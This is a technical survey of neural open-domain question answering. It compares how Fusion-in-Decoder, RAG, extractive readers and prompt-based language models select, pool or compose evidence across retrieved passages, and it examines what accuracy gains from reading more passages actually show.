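# Do neural reading models combine evidence across retrieved passages? Tests against single-passage readers

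## How question-answering systems retrieve and read passages

Open-domain question answering means answering a factual question from a large body of text, such as Wikipedia, without being given the document that contains the answer. Most neural systems for this have two parts. A retriever searches the text and returns short passages, often of about 100 words, and a reader uses the question and those passages to produce an answer. Izacard and Grave (2020), in *Leveraging Passage Retrieval with Generative Models for Open Domain Question Answering*, introduced a reader called Fusion-in-Decoder (FiD), which takes in up to 100 passages at once, and they credited it with combining evidence from them. Fajcik, Docekal and colleagues (2021), in *R2-D2*, built a reader that processes each passage with no access to the others, and it did about as well as FiD on some of the same benchmarks. They concluded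 that combining evidence was "either not learned or not necessary" there. To determine whether the model failed to learn this or the questions did not require it, one first has to know where in each system one passage can affect another.

According to *Retrieving and Reading* (Zhu, Lei and colleagues, 2021), the open-domain task dates from 1999, when the Text REtrieval Conference asked systems to find short snippets containing an answer in a collection of news articles. Early systems analysed the question (a "when" question calls for a date), searched for documents, and extracted an answer with hand-built rules. Neural networks later took over the extraction. They came from reading comprehension, a related task in which the model usually receives a text known to contain the answer. A retriever instead returns dozens of passages, most of them useless, so every reader design is in part a way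 of adapting a single-text model to many texts.

### From a question to a set of passages

An example from *Dense Passage Retrieval for Open-Domain Question Answering* by Karpukhin, Oğuz and colleagues (2020) shows what the retriever and reader have to do. One passage that answers the question "Who is the bad guy in lord of the rings?" mentions an actor "best known for portraying the villain Sauron".

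To build their corpus, Karpukhin and colleagues took the English Wikipedia of 20 December 2018, removed tables, infoboxes and lists, and split each article into non-overlapping blocks of 100 words. This gave 21,015,324 passages, each preceded by its article's title. FiD and R2-D2 use the same snapshot, split the same way, which removes one possible source of difference between them. Wang, Ng and colleagues (2019) point out in *Multi-passage BERT* that an answer near a passage boundary loses some of its context, so they let neighbouring passages overlap by 50 words.

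The retriever then has to find the Sauron passage among 21 million. The traditional tool is BM25, a formula that scores a passage by the question's words it contains, with more weight on rare words. BM25 has trouble here, because the passage says "villain" where the question says "bad guy". The dense passage retriever (DPR) of Karpukhin and colleagues uses two neural networks instead, one for questions and one for passages. Each turns its text into a list of 768 numbers, and the score of a passage is the dot product of the two lists:

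sim(q, p) = E_Q(q) · E_P(p)

Training raises this score for a question and a passage that answers it. It lowers the score for passages that belong to other questions in the same batch, and for a decoy passage that shares many words with the question but lacks the answer. Since E_P does not depend on the question, the system can encode all the passages in advance, then retrieve passages for a new question with a fast search for the nearest vectors.

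This formula scores each passage independently of the others. The retriever returns the k highest-scoring passages, with k usually between 20 and 100, and does not favour sets of passages that complement each other.

Some systems add a reranker between the retriever and the reader. It processes the question and a passage as one input, so it can compare their words in detail, but it has to run separately for every pair, which rules it out for the full corpus. In R2-D2, the retriever passes on 200 passages, the reranker rescores them, and the readers get the best 24 or 25. This reranker also scores each passage alone. *NeurIPS 2020 EfficientQA Competition* (Min, Boyd-Graber and colleagues, 2021) describes an earlier entry by the same team whose reranker joined the retrieved passages before scoring them, so some mixing across passages happened before the reader ran.

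### The extractive reader

An extractive reader answers by picking a span of words out of a passage. The one in R2-D2 joins the question and a single passage into one input and runs it through a pretrained encoder, which produces a vector for each token (a word or a piece of one). It multiplies each vector by a learned "start" vector to score that token as the beginning of the answer, and by a learned "end" vector to score it as the end. It repeats this for every passage, up to 128. If "Sauron" appears in one passage and "Saruman" in another, each gets a start score at this stage that doesn't depend on the other passage.

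The scores then have to become probabilities. The reader applies a softmax, which exponentiates each score and divides by the total, and the total runs over every token of every passage:

P(answer starts at token i of passage p) = exp(s(i, p)) / Σ exp(s(j, r)), summed over all passages r and all their tokens j

End positions are scored the same way. R2-D2 also computes a probability for the start and end as a pair and another for the passage as a whole. It multiplies the four probabilities and returns the span with the highest product.

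The sum over all passages goes back to *Simple and Effective Multi-Paragraph Reading Comprehension* (Clark and Gardner, 2017), which named it shared normalisation. Before that, models were usually trained with a softmax inside each passage, and at test time the highest-scoring span from any passage was chosen. Adding 10 to every score in a passage leaves the probabilities inside that passage unchanged, so this training never forces the scores of two passages onto one scale. Models trained only on passages containing an answer also never had to learn what a useless passage looks like. For the question "Who was Warsz?", one such model gave a low score to the correct answer, "nobleman", and a higher one to "Maria Sklodowska-Curie", from a passage about famous people born in Warsaw. With shared normalisation, a high score in the wrong passage takes probability away from the right answer, so training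 penalises it.

Despite its name, *Multi-passage BERT*, the model of Wang and colleagues, does not read passages jointly. It encodes and scores each passage independently and combines the scores only in the softmax. The denominator in the formula is the same for every candidate, so the ranking at test time depends only on the raw scores, each computed from one passage. Shared normalisation does, however, change how the model learns to score. All the extractive readers described so far are single-passage readers, meaning that the model processes each passage without the others and the system compares or adds up the outputs only afterwards.

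DPR's own reader belongs to the same family but has a slightly different last step. It normalises start and end scores within each passage, gives each passage a separate selection score, and returns the best span from the passage with the highest selection score.

### Fusion-in-Decoder

FiD is a generative reader. It writes its answer token by token, which need not appear word for word in any passage. Izacard and Grave built it on T5, a pretrained model with an encoder that turns input text into vectors and a decoder that writes output text. Both use attention, which recomputes a token's vector as a weighted mixture of other tokens' vectors.

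The first half of the process looks much like the extractive reader. The system joins the question to the title and text of one passage, with a short label before each part, and the encoder processes that input on its own. Tokens attend to each other within a passage, never across passages. After this the two designs part ways. FiD does not score anything yet but lays the encoder's outputs end to end. In the notation of Sachan, Reddy and colleagues (2021), in *End-to-End Training of Multi-Document Reader and Retriever*, who use the same reader, the result for K passages is

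X = [enc(x₁); enc(x₂); … ; enc(x_K)]

where x₁ is the question joined to the first passage, and so on. X has one row for each token of each passage. With their settings, 50 passages of 512 tokens, that makes 25,600 rows of 768 numbers. The decoder attends to all of these rows, and to the tokens it has already written, each time it writes another token. The probability of an answer a is the product of the probabilities of its tokens:

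P(a | q, Z) = Π P(aₜ | a₁ … aₜ₋₁, q, Z)

Here Z is the whole set of passages, and it stands behind the bar at every step.

When the decoder is about to write "Sauron", it weights the rows from all the passages against one another and passes the resulting mixture to its next layer, which attends to all the rows again. A name in passage 3 can therefore change how much weight the decoder gives to rows from passage 7. This makes FiD a multi-passage reader, because the content of one passage can affect how the model uses another before the answer is fixed. The architecture allows this but does not guarantee that a trained model will do it.

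Encoding the passages separately takes much less computation than letting them interact in the encoder too. Izacard and Grave cut each input to 250 tokens, so 100 passages come to 25,000 tokens. If every token attended to every other, each encoder layer would compare 625 million pairs. Separate encoding reduces this to 100 × 250², or 6.25 million. The computation needed for encoding then grows linearly with the number of passages rather than quadratically.

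### The original RAG model

Retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG, now refers to nearly any system that retrieves text and then generates from it. The model that introduced the name was more specific. The reader that Lewis, Perez and colleagues (2020), in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks*, proposed is generative like FiD, but it conditions on one passage at a time and weights the results:

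P(a | q) = Σ P(p | q) · P(a | q, p), summed over the top k passages p

The first factor is the retriever's estimate of how relevant passage p is. The second comes from the generator, which receives only the question and passage p. The sum is an approximation because it leaves out every passage outside the top k.

Suppose three passages have weights 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. The generator reads them one at a time and gives "Sauron" probabilities of 0.4, 0.7 and 0.6, and "Saruman" probabilities of 0.5, 0.1 and 0.1. The top passage alone would favour Saruman. When the probabilities are multiplied by the passage weights and added, Sauron gets 0.20 + 0.21 + 0.12 = 0.53 and Saruman gets 0.25 + 0.03 + 0.02 = 0.30, so the model answers Sauron. The other two passages change the answer, although the generator never reads any of the passages together.

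This design was chosen because the sum lets the error signal from a wrong answer reach the retriever as well as the generator, so the two can train together using only questions and answers. The drawback, according to Chen, Zhang and Choi (2022) in *Rich Knowledge Sources Bring Complex Knowledge Conflicts*, is that the model ignores interactions between the passages, which FiD can represent while decoding.

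That verdict fits the version above, which Lewis and colleagues call RAG-Sequence, but it fits their second version, RAG-Token, a little less well. RAG-Token computes a new weighted sum at each token, so different passages can dominate different parts of one output. When the model wrote a quiz clue about Hemingway, one passage dominated at the start of "The Sun Also Rises" and another at the start of "A Farewell to Arms". Each step also conditions on the tokens written so far, whichever passages they came from. Information from one passage can therefore affect how the model uses another, but only through the output text, and an answer of one or two words can hardly carry much information.

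### All passages in one prompt

Large language models have mostly replaced these purpose-built readers. *Beyond Independent Passages* (2025) describes how early systems paired the question with one document at a time and merged the outputs, followed by FiD and then by systems that simply append all the retrieved documents to the model's input. *Parallel Context-of-Experts Decoding for Retrieval Augmented Generation* (2026) describes this last approach as standard. Systems still use retrieval, even though prompts can now be longer, because putting all the available text into the prompt takes a lot of computation. *Retrieval from Within* (2026) adds that even models that accept very long inputs remain unreliable when the relevant evidence is sparse and scattered.

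For a model that writes from left to right, *Self-Augmenting Retrieval for Diffusion Language Models* (2026) gives the probability of a response x as

P(x | q, D) = Π P(xᵢ | x₁ … xᵢ₋₁, q, D)

with D standing for all the retrieved passages. On paper this is FiD's formula over again. The difference lies inside the network. In FiD the passages first meet in the decoder, after the encoder has finished with each of them. In a single prompt, tokens can attend across passages from the first layer on, so the model's representation of one passage may already depend on another. In the usual left-to-right model this works in one direction only: the model encodes the fifth passage in the light of the first four, but not the first in the light of the fifth.

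Engineers can also switch off attention between passages. *ImpRAG* (2025) describes three ways for a current language model to encode passages: separately, in one sequence with attention between passages blocked, or in one sequence with full attention. Researchers can therefore run the same model with and without joint reading. Separate encoding also has a commercial advantage in speed, because a system can store the encoded documents and reuse them for later questions, whereas it has to process a long joint prompt from scratch. *Parallel Context-of-Experts Decoding* keeps documents apart for this reason. It runs one copy of the model per document and chooses each next token from among the copies' predictions, which is similar to RAG-Token.

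### Scoring the answer

The usual score is exact match (EM), the share of questions for which the predicted answer equals an accepted answer after normalisation. Normalisation lowercases both strings and removes articles, punctuation and extra spaces. If the accepted answers include "Sauron", the prediction "Sauron." counts as correct, but "The Dark Lord" counts as wrong unless it is also listed.

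This makes EM strict, sometimes unfairly. When Min and colleagues had people rate the answers of the leading systems in a 2020 competition, the accuracy of almost all of them rose by 20 to 25 per cent under the strictest definition of a correct answer. It rose twice as much when the raters accepted any reasonable interpretation of an ambiguous question. A half-point EM gap between two readers is probably weak evidence that one is better, particularly if one copies its answers from Wikipedia and the other phrases its own.

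A second measure, answer recall, evaluates the retriever by the share of questions for which at least one retrieved passage contains an accepted answer string. Karpukhin and colleagues call it top-k retrieval accuracy, and Fajcik and colleagues call it Accuracy@K. In one standard setting, DPR's top 100 passages contain an answer string for 85.4 per cent of the test questions drawn from Google searches. An extractive reader cannot score above that figure because it can only copy answers from the passages, but a generative reader can if it learned some of the missing answers in training.

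Answer recall is a loose measure of evidence, though. *Latent Retrieval for Weakly Supervised Open Domain Question Answering* (Lee, Chang and Toutanova, 2019) gives the question "How many districts are in the state of Alabama?", whose answer is "seven". A passage saying that Alabama is one of seven states with a certain tax on food contains the string but does not support the answer. The same problem affects training, because most of the data supply only a question and an answer. An extractive reader therefore typically learns from every place where the string occurs, including some unrelated to the question.

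### The questions

Three sets of questions recur in the comparisons between readers.

- **NQ-Open** consists of real queries to Google search, such as "What does the zip in zip code stand for?" Lee and colleagues made it from the larger Natural Questions dataset by keeping questions with answers of at most five tokens and discarding the documents that came with them. It has 79,168 training, 8,757 development and 3,610 test questions. The test questions carry answers from five annotators and the others from only one, so EM on the two is not directly comparable.
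- **TriviaQA** comes from Joshi, Choi and colleagues (2017), in *TriviaQA*, who collected questions that enthusiasts had written for 14 trivia and quiz-league websites and gathered documents for them afterwards. Open-domain work uses the unfiltered version without those documents, with 11,313 test questions.
- **EfficientQA** is the question set of the 2020 competition. Its organisers built it in the same way as Natural Questions but labelled it slightly later, in early 2019, so a 2018 copy of Wikipedia may lack some of the answers. Fajcik and colleagues test on its 1,800 public questions.

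Unlike questions in multi-hop datasets, these were not written to need two passages. Trivia questions can still seem to, because they combine several clues. One in TriviaQA asks who became president of the Mormons in 1844, organised their settlement in Utah in 1847 and founded Salt Lake City. The three facts could easily be in three different passages, but as Joshi and colleagues observe, a reader can get the answer, Brigham Young, from the fact about Salt Lake City alone.

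## Selecting, pooling and composing: what each kind of reader can compute

Suppose a retriever returns three passages for the Brigham Young question, one for each clue. A reader could answer from the passage that looks best, add up the support that all three give to the same name, or work out an answer from a set of facts that no single passage contains. Papers on question answering have called all three methods "aggregating" evidence. *Probabilistic Assumptions Matter* (Cheng, Chang and colleagues, 2020) uses the word for a step that either adds the probabilities of all the places where an answer occurs or keeps only the largest. *Evidence Aggregation for Answer Re-Ranking in Open-Domain Question Answering* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2017) uses it both for counting repeated answers and for joining passages that cover different parts of a question. Izacard and Grave could mean any of these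 when they write that models like FiD can "aggregate and combine evidence from multiple passages".

Some notation helps to separate them. Let s(a, p) be the support that passage p gives to answer a, where the reader computes s from the question and that passage alone. Selection returns the answer with the highest single score:

answer = the a with the largest value of max s(a, p), taken over all passages p

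Pooling returns the answer with the highest total:

answer = the a with the largest value of Σ s(a, p), summed over all passages p

Composition means deriving an answer by combining facts from different passages when no single passage is enough. The support for such an answer depends on the passages as a set, s(a, {p₁, p₂, …}), and is lost when the reader processes them one at a time.

### A pooling example

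Suppose a question asks for a year, and an extractive reader assigns these probabilities to spans in three passages:

- "1995" in passage A: 0.40
- "1996" in passage B: 0.25
- "1996" in passage C: 0.30
- all other spans together: 0.05

Selection returns 1995, because 0.40 is the highest single score. Pooling returns 1996, because 0.25 + 0.30 = 0.55. The reader never processed B and C together, so a single-passage reader can pool as long as the system adds its scores afterwards. The scores must be on one scale, which shared normalisation provides.

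Whether 1996 should win depends on whether B and C are independent reports. If they are, together they probably should outweigh one slightly stronger report. If C is a copy of B, the sum counts the same evidence twice.

### Early pooling methods

Neural models pooled evidence within a single document before they did so across retrieved passages. In *Text Understanding with the Attention Sum Reader Network*, Kadlec, Schmid and colleagues (2016) worked on questions that consist of a sentence with a missing word, which the model has to find in an accompanying text. Their model gives every position in the text a probability, then adds the probabilities of all positions where the same word occurs. Earlier models averaged the words' vectors instead. Kadlec and colleagues illustrate the danger of averaging with a text about a UFO that appeared over a city in January and again in March. If the question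 asks for the month, the average of the two vectors may lie closest to "February", whereas adding probabilities keeps January and March as separate candidates.

It also favors answers that occur often in the text. In one of the model's errors, the wrong name occurred seven times, six of them with the word "film". The right name occurred three times, once with "film". Kadlec and colleagues think this co-occurrence probably misled the model.

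Clark and Gardner used a sum too, but only in training, to cope with answer strings that also occur in irrelevant places. The training loss for start positions was

loss = −log( Σ exp(s(k)) / Σ exp(s(i)) )

where k runs over the positions at which the answer string starts and i over all positions. The loss is equally low whether the probability is spread over all the mentions or sits on one, so the model can learn to ignore the irrelevant ones. With an older reading model, this sum raised EM on one version of TriviaQA from 50.2 to 56.2. The reader received a single paragraph at a time in that experiment, so the gain came from better handling of noisy labels and not from combining passages. At test time Clark and Gardner's multi-paragraph system returned the single most confident span, which is selection.

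Wang and colleagues pooled evidence across retrieved passages at test time. They took 50 candidate answer spans from R³, an existing reader that draws each answer from one passage, and re-ranked them in several ways. One method counts how often each answer appears among the candidates, and another adds the probabilities of identical answers. Neither needs training. A third, the coverage re-ranker, joins all the passages that contain a candidate and uses a trained network to compare the joined text with the question. The table gives test EM on three sets of trivia questions. Quasar-T, SearchQA and the version of TriviaQA used here all come with their own search results.

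| Method | Quasar-T | SearchQA | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| R³ alone | 35.3 | 49.0 | 47.3 |
| Adding probabilities | 36.1 | 50.4 | 49.2 |
| Counting | 37.1 | 54.2 | 46.1 |
| Coverage re-ranker | 40.6 | 54.1 | 50.0 |
| All three combined | 42.3 | 57.0 | 50.6 |

These datasets suit pooling well, because on average 15 to 17 of the 50 or 100 passages for a question contained the correct answer string. Even so, adding probabilities gained less than two points. Wang and colleagues suggest that the reader's own probabilities dominate the total, which would mean that the largest term usually decides the sum and that pooling mostly chooses the same answer as selection. Counting gained more on two datasets and lost on the third. It also did worse with longer candidate lists. On Quasar-T development questions, EM fell from 37.8 with 50 candidates to 33.7 with 200, because wrong answers began to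 repeat as well.

Cheng and colleagues later tested maximum against sum more systematically, on TriviaQA questions paired with Wikipedia documents. The benefit of summing depended heavily on how the model was trained. For a model trained on the assumption that every occurrence of the answer string in the document is correct, summing at test time raised EM from 51.0 to 61.2. A better model was trained on the weaker assumption that at least one occurrence in the document is correct, which again puts a sum inside the training loss. It scored 70.6 with the maximum and 70.8 with the sum. On NarrativeQA, a set of questions about summaries of books and films, the sum sometimes did worse than the maximum. Their explanation is that correct answers often have several relevant mentions in TriviaQA but rarely do in NarrativeQA, so summing there can promote frequent but irrelevant strings.

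The TriviaQA tests used up to eight paragraphs from one document, so the figures may not hold exactly for separately retrieved passages. Still, pooling seems to help most when the underlying scores are poor and the right answer appears more than once. A good single-passage reader might lose little by selecting instead of pooling.

### A composition example

The next three passages contain invented facts, so a reader cannot know the answer from training.

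- Passage A: The 1987 Ostrell Prize went to Mira Tolland.
- Passage B: Mira Tolland was born in Harrowick.
- Passage C: Jonas Verrell was born in Port Casson.

The question is "Where was the winner of the 1987 Ostrell Prize born?" The answer is Harrowick, and establishing it requires both A and B.

When a reader that only scores answers within each passage processes B, its input is the question and a statement about where Tolland was born. Nothing in that input indicates whether Tolland won the prize. The input for C has the same form with different names. The reader might score one name higher than the other, but not because of who won the prize.

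We can check this by changing passage A so that the prize goes to Verrell. The right answer is now Port Casson, but the reader's scores for B and C stay the same because it computed them without A. It therefore chooses the same town as before, and gets one version of the question right and the other wrong. With k distractors like C, the same reasoning gives a success rate of 1/(k + 1), which is a half with one distractor and a tenth with nine. Pooling does not help, because each town appears in only one passage. It can even hurt when Verrell did not win, since a second passage about Verrell's birth would double the support for Port Casson.

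Without C, the reader answers correctly because the question starts with "where" and Harrowick is the only place in the passages. A reader that cannot compose at all would therefore get a perfect EM score on a benchmark of such questions without distractors.

Readers do take this route in practice. When Clark and Gardner asked the model who Warsz was, it preferred another person's name, which was at least the right type of answer. Shao and Huang (2021), in *Answering Open-Domain Multi-Answer Questions via a Recall-then-Verify Framework*, build on the same tendency. The first stage of their system guesses answers from each passage separately, using clues such as the answer type. They argue that even a weak model can find most of the valid answers this way, along with many wrong ones that a second stage has to reject.

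### What the system keeps from each passage

The reader fails in the prize example because it keeps only an answer score from each passage, not because it processes the passages separately. The score for Harrowick does not include the fact that passage B is about Tolland. If the system instead kept a written note from each passage ("Tolland won the 1987 prize", "Tolland was born in Harrowick"), a later step could read the notes together and find the answer.

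An extractive reader scores every span, so its full output for B may also include a low score for "Mira Tolland". A rule that searched the score lists for shared names could in principle connect A and B. Taking a maximum or a sum does not, because it only compares or adds scores for the same answer string.

A system can answer some questions without a note, by adding up scores from separate passages. Wang and colleagues discuss a question that asks which physicist, mathematician and astronomer discovered the first four moons of Jupiter. Isaac Newton and Galileo Galilei each appear in two passages, so counting passages produces a tie. Both Newton passages describe his occupations, while one Galileo passage gives his occupations and the other the moons. A system can break the tie by scoring each part of the question separately, taking each candidate's best passage for each part, and adding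 the results, which gives Galileo two and Newton one. *MaxShapley* (2025), a method for dividing credit among the sources of a generated answer, similarly splits the answer into key points, scores every source on every point, and adds up the best score for each point.

The coverage re-ranker goes further by reading the joined passages as one text. That makes it a multi-passage reader, but a limited one. It joins only passages that contain the candidate answer. In the prize example, the text for Harrowick would consist of B alone and the text for Port Casson of C alone. Passage A mentions neither town, so the re-ranker would never use it. It can check several clues about one candidate but cannot follow a link through a third name. (The Galileo question is also fairly easy in this respect, because the passage about the moons would have been enough by itself.)

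Shao and Huang avoid this restriction. For each candidate, their system ranks the passages containing it above all others, then fills the remaining places with those closest in meaning to the question and candidate together. Passage A can enter at this second step, and a FiD-style model then reads the whole set.

The coverage re-ranker uses early combination, in which passages interact while the model is encoding them. The reader that Shao and Huang use, like a system that keeps only scores or notes, uses late combination, in which the model finishes encoding each passage before anything from another passage can affect it. Late combination can still support composition, but the record from each passage has to include facts whose relevance is not yet apparent. The model that writes the note for B cannot access A, so it must keep Tolland's birthplace, and likewise the birthplace in every distractor.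 A short summary might easily drop the one that matters. Full token vectors keep much more but leave more work for the later step.

### Placing RAG, FiD and language models

RAG-Sequence, the simpler version of the original RAG model, is a pooling reader. *Variational Open-Domain Question Answering* (Liévin, Motzfeldt and colleagues, 2023) writes the same sum in a general form, over every document in the corpus, and notes that it covers extractive, generative and multiple-choice systems. So a reader that generates its answer does not necessarily compose evidence. In the prize example, the generator would favour Harrowick when reading B and Port Casson when reading C. The retriever's weights could break the tie, but the retriever also scores each passage alone, against a question that doesn't mention Tolland.

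A generative reader, however, can pool more widely than an extractive one, because a passage that hints at an answer without containing its exact wording can still raise that answer's probability. Lewis and colleagues report that RAG correctly answered 11.8 per cent of the questions from Natural Questions for which no retrieved passage contained the answer, though some of those correct answers presumably came from its training.

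RAG-Token, which computes a new weighted sum for each token, is identical to RAG-Sequence when the output is one token long. With a longer output, it could solve the prize question. If the model first wrote "Mira Tolland, who was born in", the generator could use those words when reading B and C, and B would fit better. The output would then serve as the written note. The quiz clue about Hemingway, which Lewis and colleagues give as an example of mixing two documents, is weaker evidence than it looks, because the documents may have supplied little more than the start of each book title. After the first token of each title, the weights on the documents evened out, and the generator could complete "The Sun Also Rises" from its opening words without any retrieval.

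FiD keeps a vector for every token of every passage, so composition is possible, but only in the decoder. The encoder computes the vectors for B from the question and B alone, so they are the same whether A names Tolland or Verrell and can't mark Harrowick as the right answer. The decoder could make the connection in two steps. In one layer, attention to passage A brings the name Tolland into the decoder's current vector, without the decoder having to write the name. In a later layer, attention based on that vector gives more weight to the part of B where Tolland and Harrowick occur together than to the matching part of C.

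The same mechanism can also select, by putting nearly all its attention on one passage, or do something close to pooling, when several passages support the same answer. Training rewards whichever method produces the right answer, so the decoder need not learn the two-step route if matching the answer type is enough. *Context Quality Matters in Training Fusion-in-Decoder for Extractive Open-Domain Question Answering* (2024) points out that FiD's prediction does not depend on the order of the passages, because the encoding ignores their position. A maximum and a sum do not depend on order either, so this property does not show which method the model has learned.

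Joint reading can also let passages interfere with each other. Shao and Huang studied questions with several valid answers where a FiD-style reader had given one valid answer but missed another that its passages contained. They replaced some of the passages containing the answer it had given with passages that contained no valid answer. In 43.6 per cent of 179 such questions, the reader then produced an answer it had missed. One passage clearly affected how the reader used another, but not by supplying a missing fact, so evidence of influence between passages is not enough to show composition, although composition requires it.

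An extractive reader can also combine passages early. *FiE* (Kedia, Zaidi and Lee, 2022) adds ten extra tokens to the encoder. In every layer, these tokens attend to all tokens of all passages, and each passage's tokens attend to the extra tokens. Tolland's name can pass from A to an extra token in one layer and from there to B in the next, so B's vector for Harrowick can already reflect that name before the reader scores any span. FiE then pools as well, by summing the probabilities of identical strings.

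A language model with all the passages in one prompt has the most ways to combine them. If A comes before B, the vectors for B can reflect the winner's name. Otherwise, the model can connect the two passages only at later tokens, somewhat as in FiD. The model can also write "The winner was Mira Tolland" before it answers, which reduces the problem to two separate lookups. Like FiD, it may still rely on one passage and the answer type when those are enough.

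### Synergy and redundancy between passages

Informally, two passages are redundant when having both adds less than their separate contributions would suggest, and synergistic when it adds more. Let v be the score that a reader gives to a fixed answer with a certain set of passages. The interaction between passages A and B is then

v(A, B) − v(A) − v(B) + v(none)

The last term adds back the closed-book score, because v(A) and v(B) both include it and subtracting them removes it once too often. Suppose the closed-book probability of the right answer is 0.1, and either of two identical passages, or both together, raises it to 0.8. The interaction is 0.8 − 0.8 − 0.8 + 0.1 = −0.7, which indicates redundancy. *MultiSHAP* (2025) applies the same formula to parts of an image and words of a question, and interprets a negative value as either redundancy or conflict.

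Redundancy in this sense differs from similarity. Koopman (2026), in *How retriever redundancy and diversity impact RAG effectiveness*, notes that a retrieval system cannot observe which documents lead to a correct answer, so it uses similar wording or meaning as a proxy. In the prize example, B and C are worded almost identically, but only B supports the answer. A filter that removed near-duplicates could discard B and keep C.

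The prize example also shows that the interaction depends on which other passages are present. Let v be the probability that a reader gives to Harrowick. A reader that composes gives 0 with C alone, 0 with A and C, 0.5 with B and C, and 1 with all three, so the interaction between A and B is 1 − 0 − 0.5 + 0 = 0.5. A single-passage reader still gives 0.5 with all three, so its interaction is 0. Without C, both readers answer Harrowick whenever B is present, so the interaction is 1 − 0 − 1 + 0 = 0 for both and doesn't distinguish them. *MultiSHAP* handles this dependence by averaging the interaction over all possible sets of other inputs.

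A positive interaction does not prove composition, either. In the example with the years, let v be 1 if the system returns 1996 and 0 otherwise, with passage A always present. Neither B nor C alone gives 1996 more support than the 0.40 for 1995, but together they do. Their interaction is therefore 1 − 0 − 0 + 0 = 1, even though the system only added two numbers. If v is instead the total support for 1996, with the original figures held fixed, the interaction is 0.55 − 0.25 − 0.30 + 0 = 0. Measuring accuracy can therefore make pooling look like synergy, so it is safer to measure the score before the system chooses an answer.

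Even then, the interaction depends on the scale. If two passages each double the probability of an answer, from 0.1 to 0.2 and together to 0.4, the interaction is 0.1 in probabilities but exactly 0 in logarithms. *Information Dynamics of Language Communication* (2026) uses the logarithmic scale. Its index is the information that all sources together give about a text, minus the sum of what each gives alone, with every term estimated as the difference in log-likelihood with and without the source. For two sources, this reduces to the formula above. The sign is a matter of convention. *Revisiting RAG Retrievers* (Zheng, Kalaev and colleagues, 2026), which compares retrievers rather than passages, defines its measure so that positive means redundant.

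Measures that give each passage a single number can miss how the passages combine. In *Quantifying Retriever-Generator Alignment in RAG with Local Explanations*, Randl, Rocchietti and colleagues (2026) take the answer that a language model wrote with all its documents and recompute the probability of the answer's tokens with different subsets of those documents. From these probabilities they estimate each document's Shapley value, which is its average contribution over all possible orders of adding the documents. Suppose two passages together raise a score from 0 to 1. If each alone gives 0.5, their contributions add up. If each alone gives 1, they are redundant, and if each alone gives 0, the reader needs both. Each passage's Shapley value is 0.5 in all three cases, but the interaction, which is the joint score minus the sum of the separate scores, is 0, −1 and 1 respectively.

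## Accuracy gains from reading more passages

Izacard and Grave inferred that FiD combines evidence from the way its accuracy changed with the number of passages. Their argument runs as follows.

1. FiD keeps improving as it reads more. Between 10 and 100 passages, the EM of their smaller model on validation questions rose by about 6 points on TriviaQA and 3.5 on Natural Questions.
2. Most extractive readers seem to peak at around 10 to 20 passages.
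3. Generative models are therefore good at combining information from several passages.

The conclusion rests on the unstated assumption that a reader unable to combine passages would have stopped improving early. But a reader that only selects among passages can also improve when given more of them, because they are more likely to include one that contains the answer. Later work also found that the accuracy of extractive readers need not peak early.

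### How much answer recall explains

Chen and colleagues report answer recall for different numbers of passages:

| Passages | NQ-Open (%) | TriviaQA (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 48.5 | 67.1 |
| 5 | 72.9 | 81.7 |
| 20 | 83.1 | 85.7 |
| 50 | 86.8 | 87.2 |
| 100 | 88.7 | 87.9 |

The 100-passage row uses a ready-made FiD model whose retriever had learned from the reader, while the rows for smaller counts use FiD trained for the study on passages from DPR. Part of the last gain, from 86.8 to 88.7, may therefore come from a better retriever.

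Suppose a reader only selects, and finds the right answer in a fixed share c of the questions whose passages contain it. If R(k) is the answer recall with k passages, and we ignore the few questions it gets right without the answer string, then

EM(k) = c · R(k)

With 100 passages, the FiD model that Chen and colleagues tested correctly answered about 59 per cent of the NQ-Open questions whose answers appeared in the retrieved passages, and 82 per cent of those on TriviaQA. Recall at 10 passages must lie between the figures for 5 and 20, so on NQ-Open it rises by 6 to 16 points between 10 and 100 passages. If the 59 per cent share stays constant, that rise adds 3 to 9 points of exact match (EM). FiD gained 3.5 points, so higher recall could account for the whole gain.

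On TriviaQA, higher recall probably can't explain the whole gain. Recall rises by only 2 to 6 points, which is worth 2 to 5 points of EM, while FiD gained about 6. This estimate is rough because it takes c from a larger FiD model than the one behind the curve, but it suggests that FiD also got better at questions whose answer was already among the first 10 passages.

The gain could come from composition or from pooling, since an average of 21.5 of the 100 TriviaQA passages mention the answer. Selection is also possible, because answer recall counts passages that contain the right string by accident. If the only match in the first 10 passages is accidental and passage 40 supports the answer, a reader that only selects can improve by using passage 40 while answer recall stays the same.

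The reranker in R2-D2 improves the set of passages without adding to it. Fajcik and colleagues gave their version of FiD the retriever's top 25 passages, then the reranker's top 25. With reranking, EM on TriviaQA rose from 65.4 to 69.1, above the 67.6 that Izacard and Grave's large model reached with 100 passages. On NQ-Open it rose from 49.9 to 50.7, a little below that model's 51.4. So 25 reranked passages worked about as well as 100 passages without reranking, as one would expect if a long list helps mainly because it contains a few good passages.

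### Did extractive readers really peak early?

Izacard and Grave cite two 2019 papers for the early peak. Both papers varied the number of passages on questions from SQuAD, whose annotators wrote questions about a Wikipedia paragraph in front of them. FiD's gains were on questions from outside SQuAD.

Yang, Xie and colleagues (2019), in *End-to-End Open-Domain Question Answering with BERTserini*, found that accuracy levelled off as the reader was given more paragraphs, but did not fall. EM increased little after about 10 paragraphs, though it still rose from 36.6 with 29 paragraphs to 38.6 with 100. Answer recall rose from 75.0 to 85.8 over the same range, so the gain in EM was less than a fifth of the gain in recall. Yang and colleagues attributed most of the remaining errors to scoring. The reader often found the right span in one paragraph but gave a higher score to a wrong span in another.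 It had been trained on single paragraphs that contained the answer, and the system averaged its score with the BM25 score.

In the second source, the Multi-passage BERT paper, Wang and colleagues measured F1, which gives partial credit for overlapping words, as they increased the number of passages. When the model normalised its scores within each passage, F1 fell significantly. With normalisation shared across passages, F1 rose at first and flattened after about 10 passages. When they also multiplied in each passage's score from a separate ranker, the model did better with more passages. All of these versions are single-passage readers, so the drop came from how the system compared scores.

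Fajcik and colleagues then tested this on NQ-Open by training several small extractive readers, each on a different number of passages, and testing each one with different numbers. Accuracy rose with the number of passages in both training and testing, and levelled off only around 128. Since their reader only selects at test time, this result is a direct counterexample to the unstated assumption. They note that it goes against the belief based on the two earlier papers and on FiD.

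Their large extractive reader, which did about as well as FiD on some benchmarks, also scored almost the same on NQ-Open with 24 reranked passages as with 128 in the retriever's order (50.7 and 50.8 EM). Like FiD, it seems to need the long list to make up for imperfect retrieval.

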